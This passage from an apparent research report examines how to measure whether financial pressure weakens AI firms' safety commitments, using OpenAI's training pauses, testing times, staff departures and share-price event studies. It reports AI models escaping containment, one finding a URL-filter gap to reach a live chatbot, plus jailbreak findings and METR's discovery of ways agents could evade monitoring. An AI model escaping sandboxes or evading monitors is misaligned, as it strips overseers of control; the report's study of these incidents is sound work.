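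On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons. The largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. The firm wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

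The new rules required stronger barriers between experiments and the internet. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in. Previously OpenAI had monitored only some of this work. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff who receive a serious alert have another 30 minutes to show that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

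These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a model that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety argument had assumed the model could not access the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed and tested the system.

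OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision to halt development on or just after 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving government websites. Both dates may be right, since the firm stopped one run before the others. But a study with an event window of a few days would have to choose between them, and OpenAI had no listed shares whose price might show when investors learned of the pause.

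On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November it announced that it now trained frontier models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway, the system stops the job automatically. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)).

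OpenAI published all these rules in posts separate from its framework. A study based on Zhu's record of the framework would therefore show a weakening in 2025 and no change in 2026, even though that year the firm arguably ignored one safeguard and then twice halted its most valuable work.

It is less clear whether the pauses went beyond OpenAI's promises. The framework already required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Calvin, Johnston and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network suspected that the models in the Hugging Face break-in had met the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this, and in September it called Astra the first model it had rated Critical. If the critics are right, in August OpenAI was only doing, late, what it had already promised to do. Johnston conceded that the framework's wording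 left room for doubt, because one test for Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels".

OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause, since lawmakers were pressing AI firms to slow down and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, called the August pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but argued that more researchers would have quit without it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported this, along with Anthropic's position that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

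That contrast makes the number of pauses a poor measure of caution. By that measure, OpenAI would have looked more cautious than Anthropic in August, partly because OpenAI's models had escaped and it had more to fix. A firm might never pause because its containment is excellent or because it ignores every warning.

### Testing time

Researchers usually see only what firms disclose about their conduct. When *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored sixteen firms on protecting model weights, eleven got zero. A zero meant that the search found no adequate public evidence, and a firm may have had good security reasons for not publishing any. A study of financial pressure therefore needs some outcome that outsiders can observe repeatedly.

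The number of days a firm spends testing a model before release is an obvious candidate for measurement, since a firm under pressure has more reason to avoid delay. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that automation and other improvements had made its evaluations faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the firm had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

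A few days later, OpenAI announced a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent model improvements, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. That supports its explanation for the shorter testing times but does not show that the faster tests were as good. No one appears to publish testing times regularly, so the trend since then is unknown.

The safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates how little can be learned from a total number of testing hours. From December 2025 to January 2026, outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, using earlier models rather than GPT-5.3-Codex itself. They spent 1,375 of those hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many requests, and found six complete ones, or about one every 229 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, testing GPT-5.3-Codex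 under somewhat different conditions, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

A firm could add days to its testing period by counting from its first automated test and then leaving the model idle. It could also spend months on tests that miss the real problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the firm paused access to an internal model after staff encountered new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not caught.

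Release dates are public, but outsiders usually learn when testing began from leaks or occasional disclosures. Astra is a partial exception. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it might be Critical and had not released it by 1 September, so outsiders know that any release would come at least 25 days after that warning. They can't work out a similar figure for most models.

### Reports, departures and spending

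The delay between a release and its safety report is much easier to measure, though the result depends on what counts as a new model. OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.3-Codex on the day of the release. Deep Think's delay would be seven days if Gallagher is right that it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but there would be no delay to measure if Google's first answer was right.

A firm can shorten the delay between a model's release and its report by publishing a thin report on time, or by calling a major upgrade an update to an old model. The GPT-5.3-Codex report was prompt but contained the admission that started the dispute, so promptness is weak evidence that a firm followed its rules. The measure has also become less useful since January 2026, when California's law began requiring large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. Most delays should now be zero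 whatever a firm's finances.

Staff departures can show a change inside a firm before its documents do. Axios named four senior people who had recently left OpenAI: Heidecke, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, chief futurist Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The dates of such departures can often be found in news reports and public career profiles, at least to the month. Junior staff attract less notice, though, and calculating a departure rate requires knowing the size of the team, which outsiders often have to guess.

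The reasons for leaving are harder to establish. A researcher may quit for a better offer, or in protest at a decision made months earlier. A firm could lower its measured departure rate by moving safety staff into product teams, where they keep their jobs but do less safety work. Financial events can also cause departures directly. If many of Anthropic's safety researchers left after its listing, some might have become rich enough to stop working. A study that treated departures as a sign of weaker safety would then find a link with the listing even if Anthropic had changed none of its practices.

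Spending seems to be better evidence than published commitments of what firms do under financial pressure, because a firm short of cash has to cut something. But US accounting rules require listed firms to report only their total research and development costs, not the part that goes to safety. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, which is unusually specific for a published estimate. Outsiders can't convert that into dollars without knowing how much computing is monitored.

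Even an exact figure for safety spending may not show whether a firm has cut back on safety. Suppose a firm spends $200 million monitoring $1 billion of computing. If better software halves the monitoring cost, spending falls by $100 million with no loss of safety. The firm could also hide a real $100 million cut by relabelling ordinary cybersecurity as AI safety. Securities filings have reliable publication dates, but their quarterly or annual totals can't show whether a cut came before or after a cash shortage in the same period.

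### Evaluators inside the firms

Outside evaluators with access to a firm's systems can check conduct more directly. METR reported in October 2026 that two researchers, one of its own and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and they found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began.

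That finding adds to OpenAI's own account. In August, OpenAI wrote that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning but had not covered every run. The two descriptions may refer to different dates or systems, but an outsider who had read only OpenAI's post would have had no reason to question its description.

Such reports are too few and too recent for a statistical study. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR, in November. A firm could get better results by limiting what the assessors examine or by fixing only the systems they are about to test. It could also influence when the public learns of a problem, since OpenAI may request delays in publication. METR's report described OpenAI's monitoring as of 21 July but appeared on 22 October,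 so a researcher who used the publication date would date the weakness three months too late, after both of OpenAI's pauses.

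## How financial pressure on an AI firm can be measured

To test whether safety commitments weaken under financial pressure, a researcher also needs a dated record of the pressure on each firm. For start-ups, the share prices of other companies can provide part of that record.

### Five possible signals

| Signal | Data source | Date to use | Firms it covers | Expected effect on pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
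| Earnings surprise | Quarterly results and analysts' forecasts | First trading session after the results | Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX (xAI's owner), and Anthropic from now on | A miss raises it |
| Funding round | Company announcements, regulatory filings, press reports | The day the money arrives, and the months before | OpenAI, and Anthropic and xAI in the past | High beforehand, disputed afterwards |
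| Cash use | Cash-flow statements, prospectuses, leaks | The quarter in which the cash ran down | Listed firms in full, start-ups patchily | Fewer months of cash raise it |
| Stock market listing | Filings and exchange records | Separate dates for filing, pricing and first trade | Anthropic and SpaceX | New cash lowers it, new shareholders may raise it |
| Rival's launch | The rival's announcement | Announcement day, or the next trading session | All the leading firms | Raises it, unless the launch enlarges the whole market |

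An earnings surprise compares a company's profit with what analysts expected:

surprise = (actual earnings per share − forecast earnings per share) / share price.

An earnings surprise is the difference between a company's actual and expected earnings per share, divided by its share price so that companies of different sizes can be compared. If analysts expected a company to earn $2.50 a share, it earned $2.40, and its shares cost $200, the surprise is −0.05%.

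An earnings miss at Alphabet is a poor measure of financial pressure on Google DeepMind, because Alphabet's earnings also reflect advertising and its other businesses. Results for Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's models, would be a closer match, but it also sells storage and ordinary computing. Earnings misses at large parent companies are therefore better used only as a check, not in the main test.

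OpenAI publishes no quarterly results, so analysts have nothing official to compare with their forecasts. The nearest thing to an earnings miss came on 8 October 2026, when AI shares fell on news that the firm's revenue was far lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI's $20bn?* (2026) called the episode a "revenue scare". Outsiders learned of the shortfall that day, but OpenAI's managers presumably knew earlier.

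A firm's own revenue target can be used in place of a forecast. According to 券商中国's *利空突袭，万亿巨头，突然跳水！啥情况？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and hoped to triple it in 2026. OpenAI had also put its monthly revenue at $2 billion. Twelve months at that rate would bring in $24 billion, about $15 billion short of the target. A fast-growing firm could still close that gap, so the shortfall is a sign of pressure only if it persists late into the year.

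Cash use gives a more direct measure:

months of cash left = cash on hand / net cash used per month.

A firm with $30 billion that spends $2.5 billion a month has enough cash for a year. Raising another $40 billion would extend that to 28 months and end the shortage immediately. But the new investors may have paid a price that makes sense only if revenue grows very quickly, and the firm may rush out products to justify that price.

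Together, these two accounts can explain any result, because a commitment weakened before the round can be attributed to a shortage of cash, and one weakened afterwards to the new expectations. The researcher therefore has to choose a prediction before looking at the commitments. One reasonable rule would count the six months before a round as pressured if the firm had less than a year of cash left, and the six months afterwards as calm. The theory about expectations could be tested separately, using only rounds that sharply raised the firm's valuation.

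A stock market listing poses the same problem, and more dates could be chosen as the event. Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidential listing papers within about two weeks of each other, by early June 2026. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both firms also released flagship models and published calls for a global slowdown in the same fortnight. A two-week event window would therefore include a model launch, a safety statement and a step towards a listing, and their effects could not be separated.

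xAI is a similar case. It deleted its limit on dishonesty in June 2026, the month in which SpaceX listed its shares. By 券商中国's account, those shares then dropped from a high of $202 to $153 in about a week. A monthly data set would show a listing, a falling share price and a weakened commitment together, but it would not show which came first.

### The event study, step by step

A list of launches treats every launch as equally threatening. An event study of share prices can grade them.

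The usual starting point is the market model, a straight line that relates a share's daily return to the market's:

expected return = a + b × market return.

The number b measures how strongly the share responds to the market. If b is 1.2, the share tends to rise by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%. The number a is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period. *The Price of Permission* (2026), which studies companies that became eligible for certain stock indices, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. The 30-day gap helps keep the effect of rumours about the event out of the estimates.

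The abnormal return (AR) on each day is the part that the line does not explain:

AR = R − (a + b × market return),

where R is the share's actual return. Adding up the abnormal returns over the event window gives the cumulative abnormal return (CAR).

*Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025), a study of how share prices respond to company reports, also uses two other definitions of a normal return: the share's average return over the past year, and the return predicted by a model with five factors, such as company size and profitability.

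In this example with invented numbers, a listed AI firm's rival launches a strong model on day 0. The researcher has estimated from the earlier period that a = 0.05% and b = 1.2 for the firm.

| Day | Firm's return | Market return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.40% | +0.20% | +0.29% | −0.69% |
| 0 | −4.20% | −1.00% | −1.15% | −3.05% |
| +1 | −0.80% | +0.30% | +0.41% | −1.21% |
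| Total | −5.40% | | −0.45% | −4.95% |

The firm's shares fell by about 5% more than the market explains. To judge whether that is unusual, the researcher needs to know how much the abnormal return normally varies. Suppose its standard deviation in the earlier period, s, was 1.5% a day. Over a window of L days, ordinary variation grows with the square root of L, so the test statistic is

t = CAR / (s × √L) = −4.95 / (1.5 × √3) = −1.91.

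Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if t is beyond about ±2, which happens by chance in roughly one window in twenty. The t for this launch falls just short of that, but on day 0 alone it is −3.05 / 1.5 = −2.03, which is significant. A researcher who chose the window after seeing the prices could therefore report either result.

Averaging over several launches reduces the noise. The standard error of the CAR is 2.6% for one launch but about 0.87% for the average of nine launches with separate three-day windows, so an average fall of 2% would be statistically significant.

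### What launches have done to share prices

The two launches with the best-known market reactions came from Chinese firms. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both were open-weight models, meaning anyone may download their trained parameters. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared the price changes around the two launches. The columns headed "relative" subtract the return of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. Taboga did not make this rough adjustment, which is equivalent to setting a to 0 and b to 1.

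| Company | DeepSeek R1 | Relative | Kimi K3 | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −1.2% | −6.5% | −3.4% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | +3.2% | −3.0% | +0.1% |
| Meta | +1.9% | +4.9% | −5.2% | −2.1% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | +0.9% | −0.5% | +2.6% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −14.0% | −4.6% | −1.5% |

The Nasdaq 100 lost about 3% each time, but different companies fell most. DeepSeek reported that it had trained R1 very cheaply, so investors expected less demand for chips, and Nvidia lost the most. Moonshot priced Kimi K3 much closer to the leading American models. In Taboga's comparison, the shares of two rival Chinese AI firms, Zhipu AI (−35.1%) and MiniMax (−17.1%), fell most. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which also develop AI models but have other large businesses, moved by between −1.3% and +3.9%. Taboga interprets Kimi K3 as news that another credible supplier had arrived, which hurt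 firms that sell little except models.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of window. Investors reacted to R1 only after early usage data and outside analyses had circulated, so Taboga measures from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. A window of one day on either side of the release would have missed Nvidia's 17% fall. The figures also depend on the benchmark. Against the S&P 500, a broader index that fell by 1.5%, Microsoft's relative return after R1 is −0.6% instead of +0.9%.

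Taboga describes the returns as unadjusted and does not treat them as estimates of the launches' effects. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip companies in general, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Any of this news could have made the falls larger or smaller.

Studying many launches at once should average out some of this interference. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) analysed 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. Each window ran from 15 trading days before the release to 15 trading days after it. The windows total 1,457 trading days in a period with fewer than 800, so many of them overlap. Björkegren therefore estimated all the effects together, assuming that the effects of neighbouring releases add up.

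The clearest results are for government bonds. Fifteen days after a release, yields on 30-year US bonds were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below trend if the release was closed and 0.11 to 0.15 points above trend if it was open. Björkegren also ran permutation tests, comparing the real pattern with 5,000 random reshuffles of the dates or of the open and closed labels. The evidence from these tests was stronger for the difference between the two kinds of release than for the rise after open ones.

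The results for shares were much weaker. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. With the 2025 releases included, the difference turned slightly positive for Google and Amazon. Björkegren considers the share results too noisy to support much confidence and warns that the release dates themselves may be related to other market movements. Even 47 launches may therefore be too few for a study of pressure on AI firms that uses six-week windows.

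*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used shorter windows and found a clearer effect. It used data on requests to more than 400 AI models through OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to different providers. For each listed company, it estimated an "AI beta", which measures how strongly the company's weekly return moves with growth in AI use. It then compared the 20% of companies with the highest AI betas to the 20% with the lowest around the time of 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

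From the release day to five trading days later, the high-beta companies did better by 1.7%. After adjustment for company size, profitability, recent momentum and similar factors, the gap was 0.9% and significant only at the 10% level. Some of the 1.7% would probably have appeared anyway, since high-beta companies also did better by 0.34% in weeks without a major release. The gap began to open before the releases, which suggests that news leaked or that investors anticipated the releases. Reactions to 36 releases by other providers were weaker. Borri and colleagues note that their data come from an early, fast-moving period and probably overrepresent expert users.

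AppLovin, which sells advertising software, has the highest AI beta in the S&P 500, while technology companies as a group average close to zero. A high AI beta therefore does not mean that a company is a rival AI lab or that a launch would threaten it. The study shows that major launches move share prices in a fairly regular way, but not how they affect competitors.

A launch can also put the most pressure on companies outside AI. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) examined share-price reactions around 24 February 2026, after Anthropic promoted its tools for rewriting old business software. Eight companies that earn money from maintaining or replacing such software, including IBM and Accenture, had an average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −6.39% over three days, with a standard error of 1.40%. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment firms averaged −2.61%, although one might have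 expected cheaper software upgrades to help them.

Gong presents the exercise as exploratory. The benchmark for the eight companies was a group of seven software companies that included Microsoft and Amazon. If those two gained from good news about AI, the eight would look worse by comparison. The eight also reacted to the same news on the same days, so they provide less independent evidence than eight separate events would.

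### From returns to a pressure score

These methods suggest a simple score for the pressure that launch j puts on firm i:

pressure = −CAR of firm i around launch j.

If a firm's shares fall by 5 percentage points more than expected when a rival launches a model, the launch scores 5. The sum of these scores over a quarter measures the competitive pressure on the firm. By this measure, Kimi K3 would be a severe shock to Zhipu AI and R1 a mild one to Alphabet, whereas a count of launches would treat the two as equal. The researcher can also calculate the scores without knowing what happened to the firms' commitments, which removes one temptation to adjust the measure to get a desired result.

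The score works best for a listed company that does little except build AI models, but the companies with the longest records of safety commitments don't fit that description. Zhipu AI had the largest reaction in Taboga's data, but METR listed it among the firms without a safety framework, so it had no framework for financial pressure to weaken.

At a diversified company, the effect is proportional to the AI business's share of the company's value. If AI models made up 10% of Alphabet's value and a launch reduced that part by a fifth, Alphabet's shares would fall by 2%. In the worked example, the standard error over three days was 2.6%, so a large loss in Google DeepMind's value could be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in Alphabet's shares. A researcher could count only launches with large scores as pressure events, but would then have fewer events to study.

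Prices also move only when news surprises investors. Björkegren notes that betting on the release date of OpenAI's GPT-5 began to move four days before the launch, and that information about the model had been coming out for months. Investors may have adjusted long before the release, when staff at rival firms were already under pressure to catch up. A launch that everyone expects could therefore put great pressure on competitors even though prices barely change when it happens.

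Finally, investors may conclude from a launch both that a competitor has caught up, which is bad for the firm, and that AI is more useful than they thought, which is good for it. Meta's shares rose after DeepSeek released R1, but a positive cumulative abnormal return (CAR) does not prove that Meta's AI staff felt no pressure. A study should therefore report its results both with the graded score and with a plain list of major launches.

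OpenAI has no listed shares, but the price of futures on its value can serve as a rough substitute for a share price. Taboga includes such futures, which are traded on cryptocurrency exchanges and let people bet on the value of OpenAI and Anthropic before they were listed. Around the release of Kimi K3, the OpenAI contract fell by 5.0% and the Anthropic contract by 1.8%. Taken at face value, Kimi K3 put more pressure on OpenAI than on Anthropic. But Taboga warns that few people may trade these contracts and that their returns are not directly comparable with those of ordinary shares.

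### Whether investors punish caution

Roberto Tallarita's argument that share prices will push Anthropic towards risk assumes that investors dislike costly safety measures. An event study can test this assumption by measuring how the share price changes after a safety announcement. If investors approve of caution because they fear accidents or lawsuits, the price would rise, and the pressure would be towards safety.

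OpenAI's pauses look like natural tests, but no published study appears to have measured how its listed partners' shares responded. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, reported the August pause on the evening of 18 August, New York time. If OpenAI announced it after the market closed, the event day for measuring the response is 19 August. For the September pause, the day investors found out matters more than the day OpenAI stopped work. *OpenAI pausiert Training neuer KI-Modelle nach weiterem Vorfall* (2026) shows the news was public by Monday 28 September.

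Even with the right dates, the partners' share prices would be an imprecise measure. If a partner's stake in OpenAI makes up 5% of the partner's value and a pause lowers OpenAI's value by 10%, the partner's shares should fall by 0.5%. If their abnormal return typically varies by 1.5% a day, it would take about 35 such pauses for an average fall of that size to become statistically significant. OpenAI has announced two. Both followed security incidents, so a fall could reflect investors' fear of the models or of legal trouble as easily as their dislike of caution.

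SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, is more exposed. It has put more than $60 billion into OpenAI, according to 券商中国. Its shares have twice fallen sharply on news that OpenAI would delay its listing, and the two cases are useful to compare because the reasons for the delay differed.

In June 2026, the press reported that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its IPO to 2027 for financial reasons. Sam Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, and advisers had offered a choice between waiting and accepting a lower one. SoftBank's shares fell by 13.8% on 26 June. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that bank shares also fell on the news.

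On Saturday 12 September, Altman confirmed the delay but gave a different reason (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). "I would say not 2026," he said in an interview, citing the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Garfinkle (2026) also reported, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, that market conditions were not to blame. When trading resumed on Monday, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13%.

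SoftBank's shares fell about as far in June, when the reported motive was money, as they did in September. Although the September fall on its own looks like a punishment for caution, a simpler explanation for both falls is that SoftBank would have to wait longer to turn its stake into cash.

Other news makes SoftBank's falls on both dates harder to interpret. On 26 June, Japan's Nikkei index fell by more than 4%, so the abnormal part of SoftBank's fall would be at most about 10% with b = 1 and under 6% with b = 2. Reports disagree about the cause of the fall on 14 September. *OpenAI sagt IPO überraschend ab, Softbank taumelt in Tokio* (2026) links SoftBank's steepest fall in three months to the cancelled listing, while Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, links it to a general fall in AI shares after calls for a slowdown. Stanciuc also reports that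 SoftBank had secured a loan of $11.87 billion for OpenAI after seeking only $10 billion. The loan could have worried shareholders about debt, but it also suggests that lenders were still willing to back the firm.

If calls for a slowdown did cause the general fall, investors may dislike industry-wide caution. An event study could easily miss this effect if it used an index of AI shares as the market return, because subtracting the industry's fall from each company's return would leave nothing abnormal. A broad index is the better benchmark for industry-wide news, while an AI index is better for a decision by one firm.

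*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) examines whether shares exposed to AI risks earn a different average return because of that exposure, which is what "priced" means in finance. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025, sorted their subjects into an existing classification of AI risks, and measured how strongly each share's price moved with unexpected news about each type.

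Only exposure to the category labelled misinformation was reliably linked to share returns. Shares with high exposure earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than shares with low exposure, after adjustment for standard factors. The unadjusted difference of 0.43% was not significant. Despite its label, the category mostly tracked government policy, and its peaks coincided with events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and technology firms' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets the result to mean that such news makes future policy clearer, and that investors want a higher return for holding shares that do badly when policy is uncertain.

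The classification also has a category for AI system safety and failures, the one closest to the frameworks' subject. Shen's articles did not produce a usable news series for it, so the study does not test whether investors respond to that risk. An average monthly return across the whole stock market also does not show what happens to one company that delays a model.

### What Anthropic's listing makes measurable

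Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, so researchers can now measure its value from its own share price instead of inferring it from Amazon's or Alphabet's. Its quarterly accounts will show how much cash it uses, and once analysts publish forecasts, researchers can compare them with its reported earnings to measure earnings surprises.

The first day of trading is a poor event to study on its own. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that they closed at $97.17. By then, investors who bought at the offer price had gained 17%, while those who bought at the first trade had lost 13%. The Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of shares on the exchange, fell 2.3% that day, and *Anthropic shares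 close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) notes that American indexes were at seven-month lows. The market model cannot be used to calculate an expected return for that day, because there are no earlier prices from which to estimate a and b.

By 4 December, Anthropic's shares had traded on only eleven days. Gong's estimates start 120 trading days before the event, which for Anthropic would mean waiting until about May 2027. *The Price of Permission* uses 250 days, which would mean waiting until November 2027. Until then, researchers can subtract the return of an index or of similar companies from Anthropic's return, but they will have only a rough idea of how much its shares normally vary.

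Anthropic's training delay, announced on 30 November, is a cleaner test of investors' attitude to caution than either of OpenAI's pauses because, according to Dario Amodei, it did not follow a security incident. But newly listed shares can be volatile. If Anthropic's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 5%, an abnormal fall of 5% would give a t-statistic of only −1. An event study could therefore miss a loss large enough to change how employees with shares feel about safety decisions.

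OpenAI will remain harder to study at least until it lists. It is also not obvious whether the delay in listing raises or lowers the pressure on the firm. The delay keeps OpenAI dependent on private investors for longer, which should increase the pressure if cash is short, but it also means the firm has no daily share price and no public shareholders watching it. A researcher could use the crypto futures, which trade at weekends and so might show the immediate response to Altman's Saturday statement. Reported funding rounds and estimates of remaining cash are still the best evidence on OpenAI's finances.

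## Whether weakened commitments follow financial pressure more often than chance

With dates for both the revisions and the pressure events, a researcher can test whether they coincide more often than they would by chance. The simplest design counts revisions made soon after a pressure event. A hazard model estimates how much an event changes the chance of a revision in a given week, and a panel event study compares firms under pressure with other firms over the same period. The main obstacle to all three is the small number of revisions, only 19 in Zhu's corpus.

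### Counting coincidences

The researcher fixes a look-back window, such as 30 days, then checks whether a pressure event fell within that window before each revision. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) sets out the statistics of this method and applies it to floods and epidemics. In the paper's data for 1950 to 2009, about 20% of epidemics came within a month after a flood in the same country, but an epidemic followed only about 7% of floods within a month.

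*Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* (2020), which applies the method to attacks and online posts, calls the first of those two percentages a precursor rate and the second a trigger rate. For AI firms, the precursor rate is the share of revisions that followed a pressure event, and the trigger rate is the share of pressure events that were followed by a revision. The precursor rate could be high even if most funding rounds passed without a revision.

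Either rate means little until the researcher knows what chance alone would produce. Suppose pressure events occur at random at a rate of k a year. A window of w days then contains kw/365 events on average, and the probability that it contains none is exp(−kw/365). The share of random dates with at least one event in the window is therefore

s = 1 − exp(−kw/365).

With twelve rival launches a year and a 30-day window, kw/365 is 0.986, and a firm that picked its revision dates at random would make 63% of its revisions (s) within 30 days of a rival's launch. With two funding rounds a year and the same window, kw/365 is 0.164 and s is 15%.

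A longer window can remove this advantage. A cash shortage might affect a firm for six months before it raises money. Two 180-day windows a year also give a kw/365 of 0.986, which brings the chance share back to 63%.

### What 19 revisions could show

If the revisions are independent, the number that coincide with an event by luck follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly j coincidences in 19 revisions is

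P(j) = 19! / (j! (19 − j)!) × s^j × (1 − s)^(19 − j).

For rival launches, the probabilities of exactly 16, 17, 18 and 19 coincidences by chance are 2.87%, 0.85%, 0.16% and 0.01%. They add up to 3.9%, so 16 coincidences would be significant at the usual 5% level. Fifteen would not be, because at least 15 would occur by chance 10.7% of the time. For funding rounds, at least six coincidences would occur by chance 5.6% of the time and at least seven 1.7% of the time, so seven would be needed for significance.

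Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If firms revise their frameworks twice as fast as usual in the 30 days after an event, the share of revisions that fall in that period rises from s to 2s / (1 + s), which is less than double because firms also revise in calm periods.

| Event | Share by chance | Share if firms revise twice as fast | Coincidences needed out of 19 | Power |
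|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival launches, 12 a year | 63% | 77% | 16 | 34% |
| Funding rounds, 2 a year | 15% | 26% | 7 | 21% |

If the share of revisions that follow a funding round itself doubled, from 15% to 30%, the power would be 35%. A study that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence against the critics, since it would miss a true doubling about two times in three under this generous definition of doubling and four times in five under the stricter one. For a study of 19 revisions to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the share would have to reach about 44%, which means firms would be revising more than four times as fast after a round as at other times.

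### The eight revisions of 2025

Part of the count can already be done with real launches. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) lists 16 major launches in 2025 by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The same four firms made all eight of that year's revisions in Zhu's corpus. Matching the two lists gives the following intervals.

| Revision | Date in 2025 | Latest launch by a rival on the list | Days earlier |
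|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February | OpenAI's o3-mini | 4 |
| xAI, second draft | 20 February | OpenAI's o3-mini | 20 |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March | Google's Gemini 2.5 | 6 |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April | Google's Gemini 2.5 | 21 |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 30 |
| xAI, first full version | 20 August | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 46 |
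| xAI, December version | 30 December | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 19 |

Seven of the eight revisions came within 30 days of a rival's launch. This isn't strong support for the argument about competition, because launches were so frequent that between 58% and 70% of the days in 2025, depending on the firm, fell within 30 days of one.

A permutation test estimates how likely this many coincidences would be by chance. The researcher keeps the launch dates fixed, moves each revision to a random date in the same year, counts the coincidences, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these simulated histories with at least as many coincidences as the real one. With only eight revisions, the researcher can calculate the p-value exactly instead of simulating it.

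| Look-back window | Revisions that follow a launch | Expected by chance | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 6 of 8 | 4.2 | 18% |
| 29 days | 6 of 8 | 5.1 | 40% |
| 30 days | 7 of 8 | 5.2 | 17% |
| 46 days | 8 of 8 | 6.4 | 16% |

None of these results is close to statistically significant. Even the perfect score at 46 days would happen by chance about one time in six. The results at 29 and 30 days differ because of one revision, Anthropic's in May, which came exactly 30 days after GPT-4.1. Eight revisions are too few to reveal anything but a very large effect, so a smaller link between financial pressure and weakened commitments remains possible.

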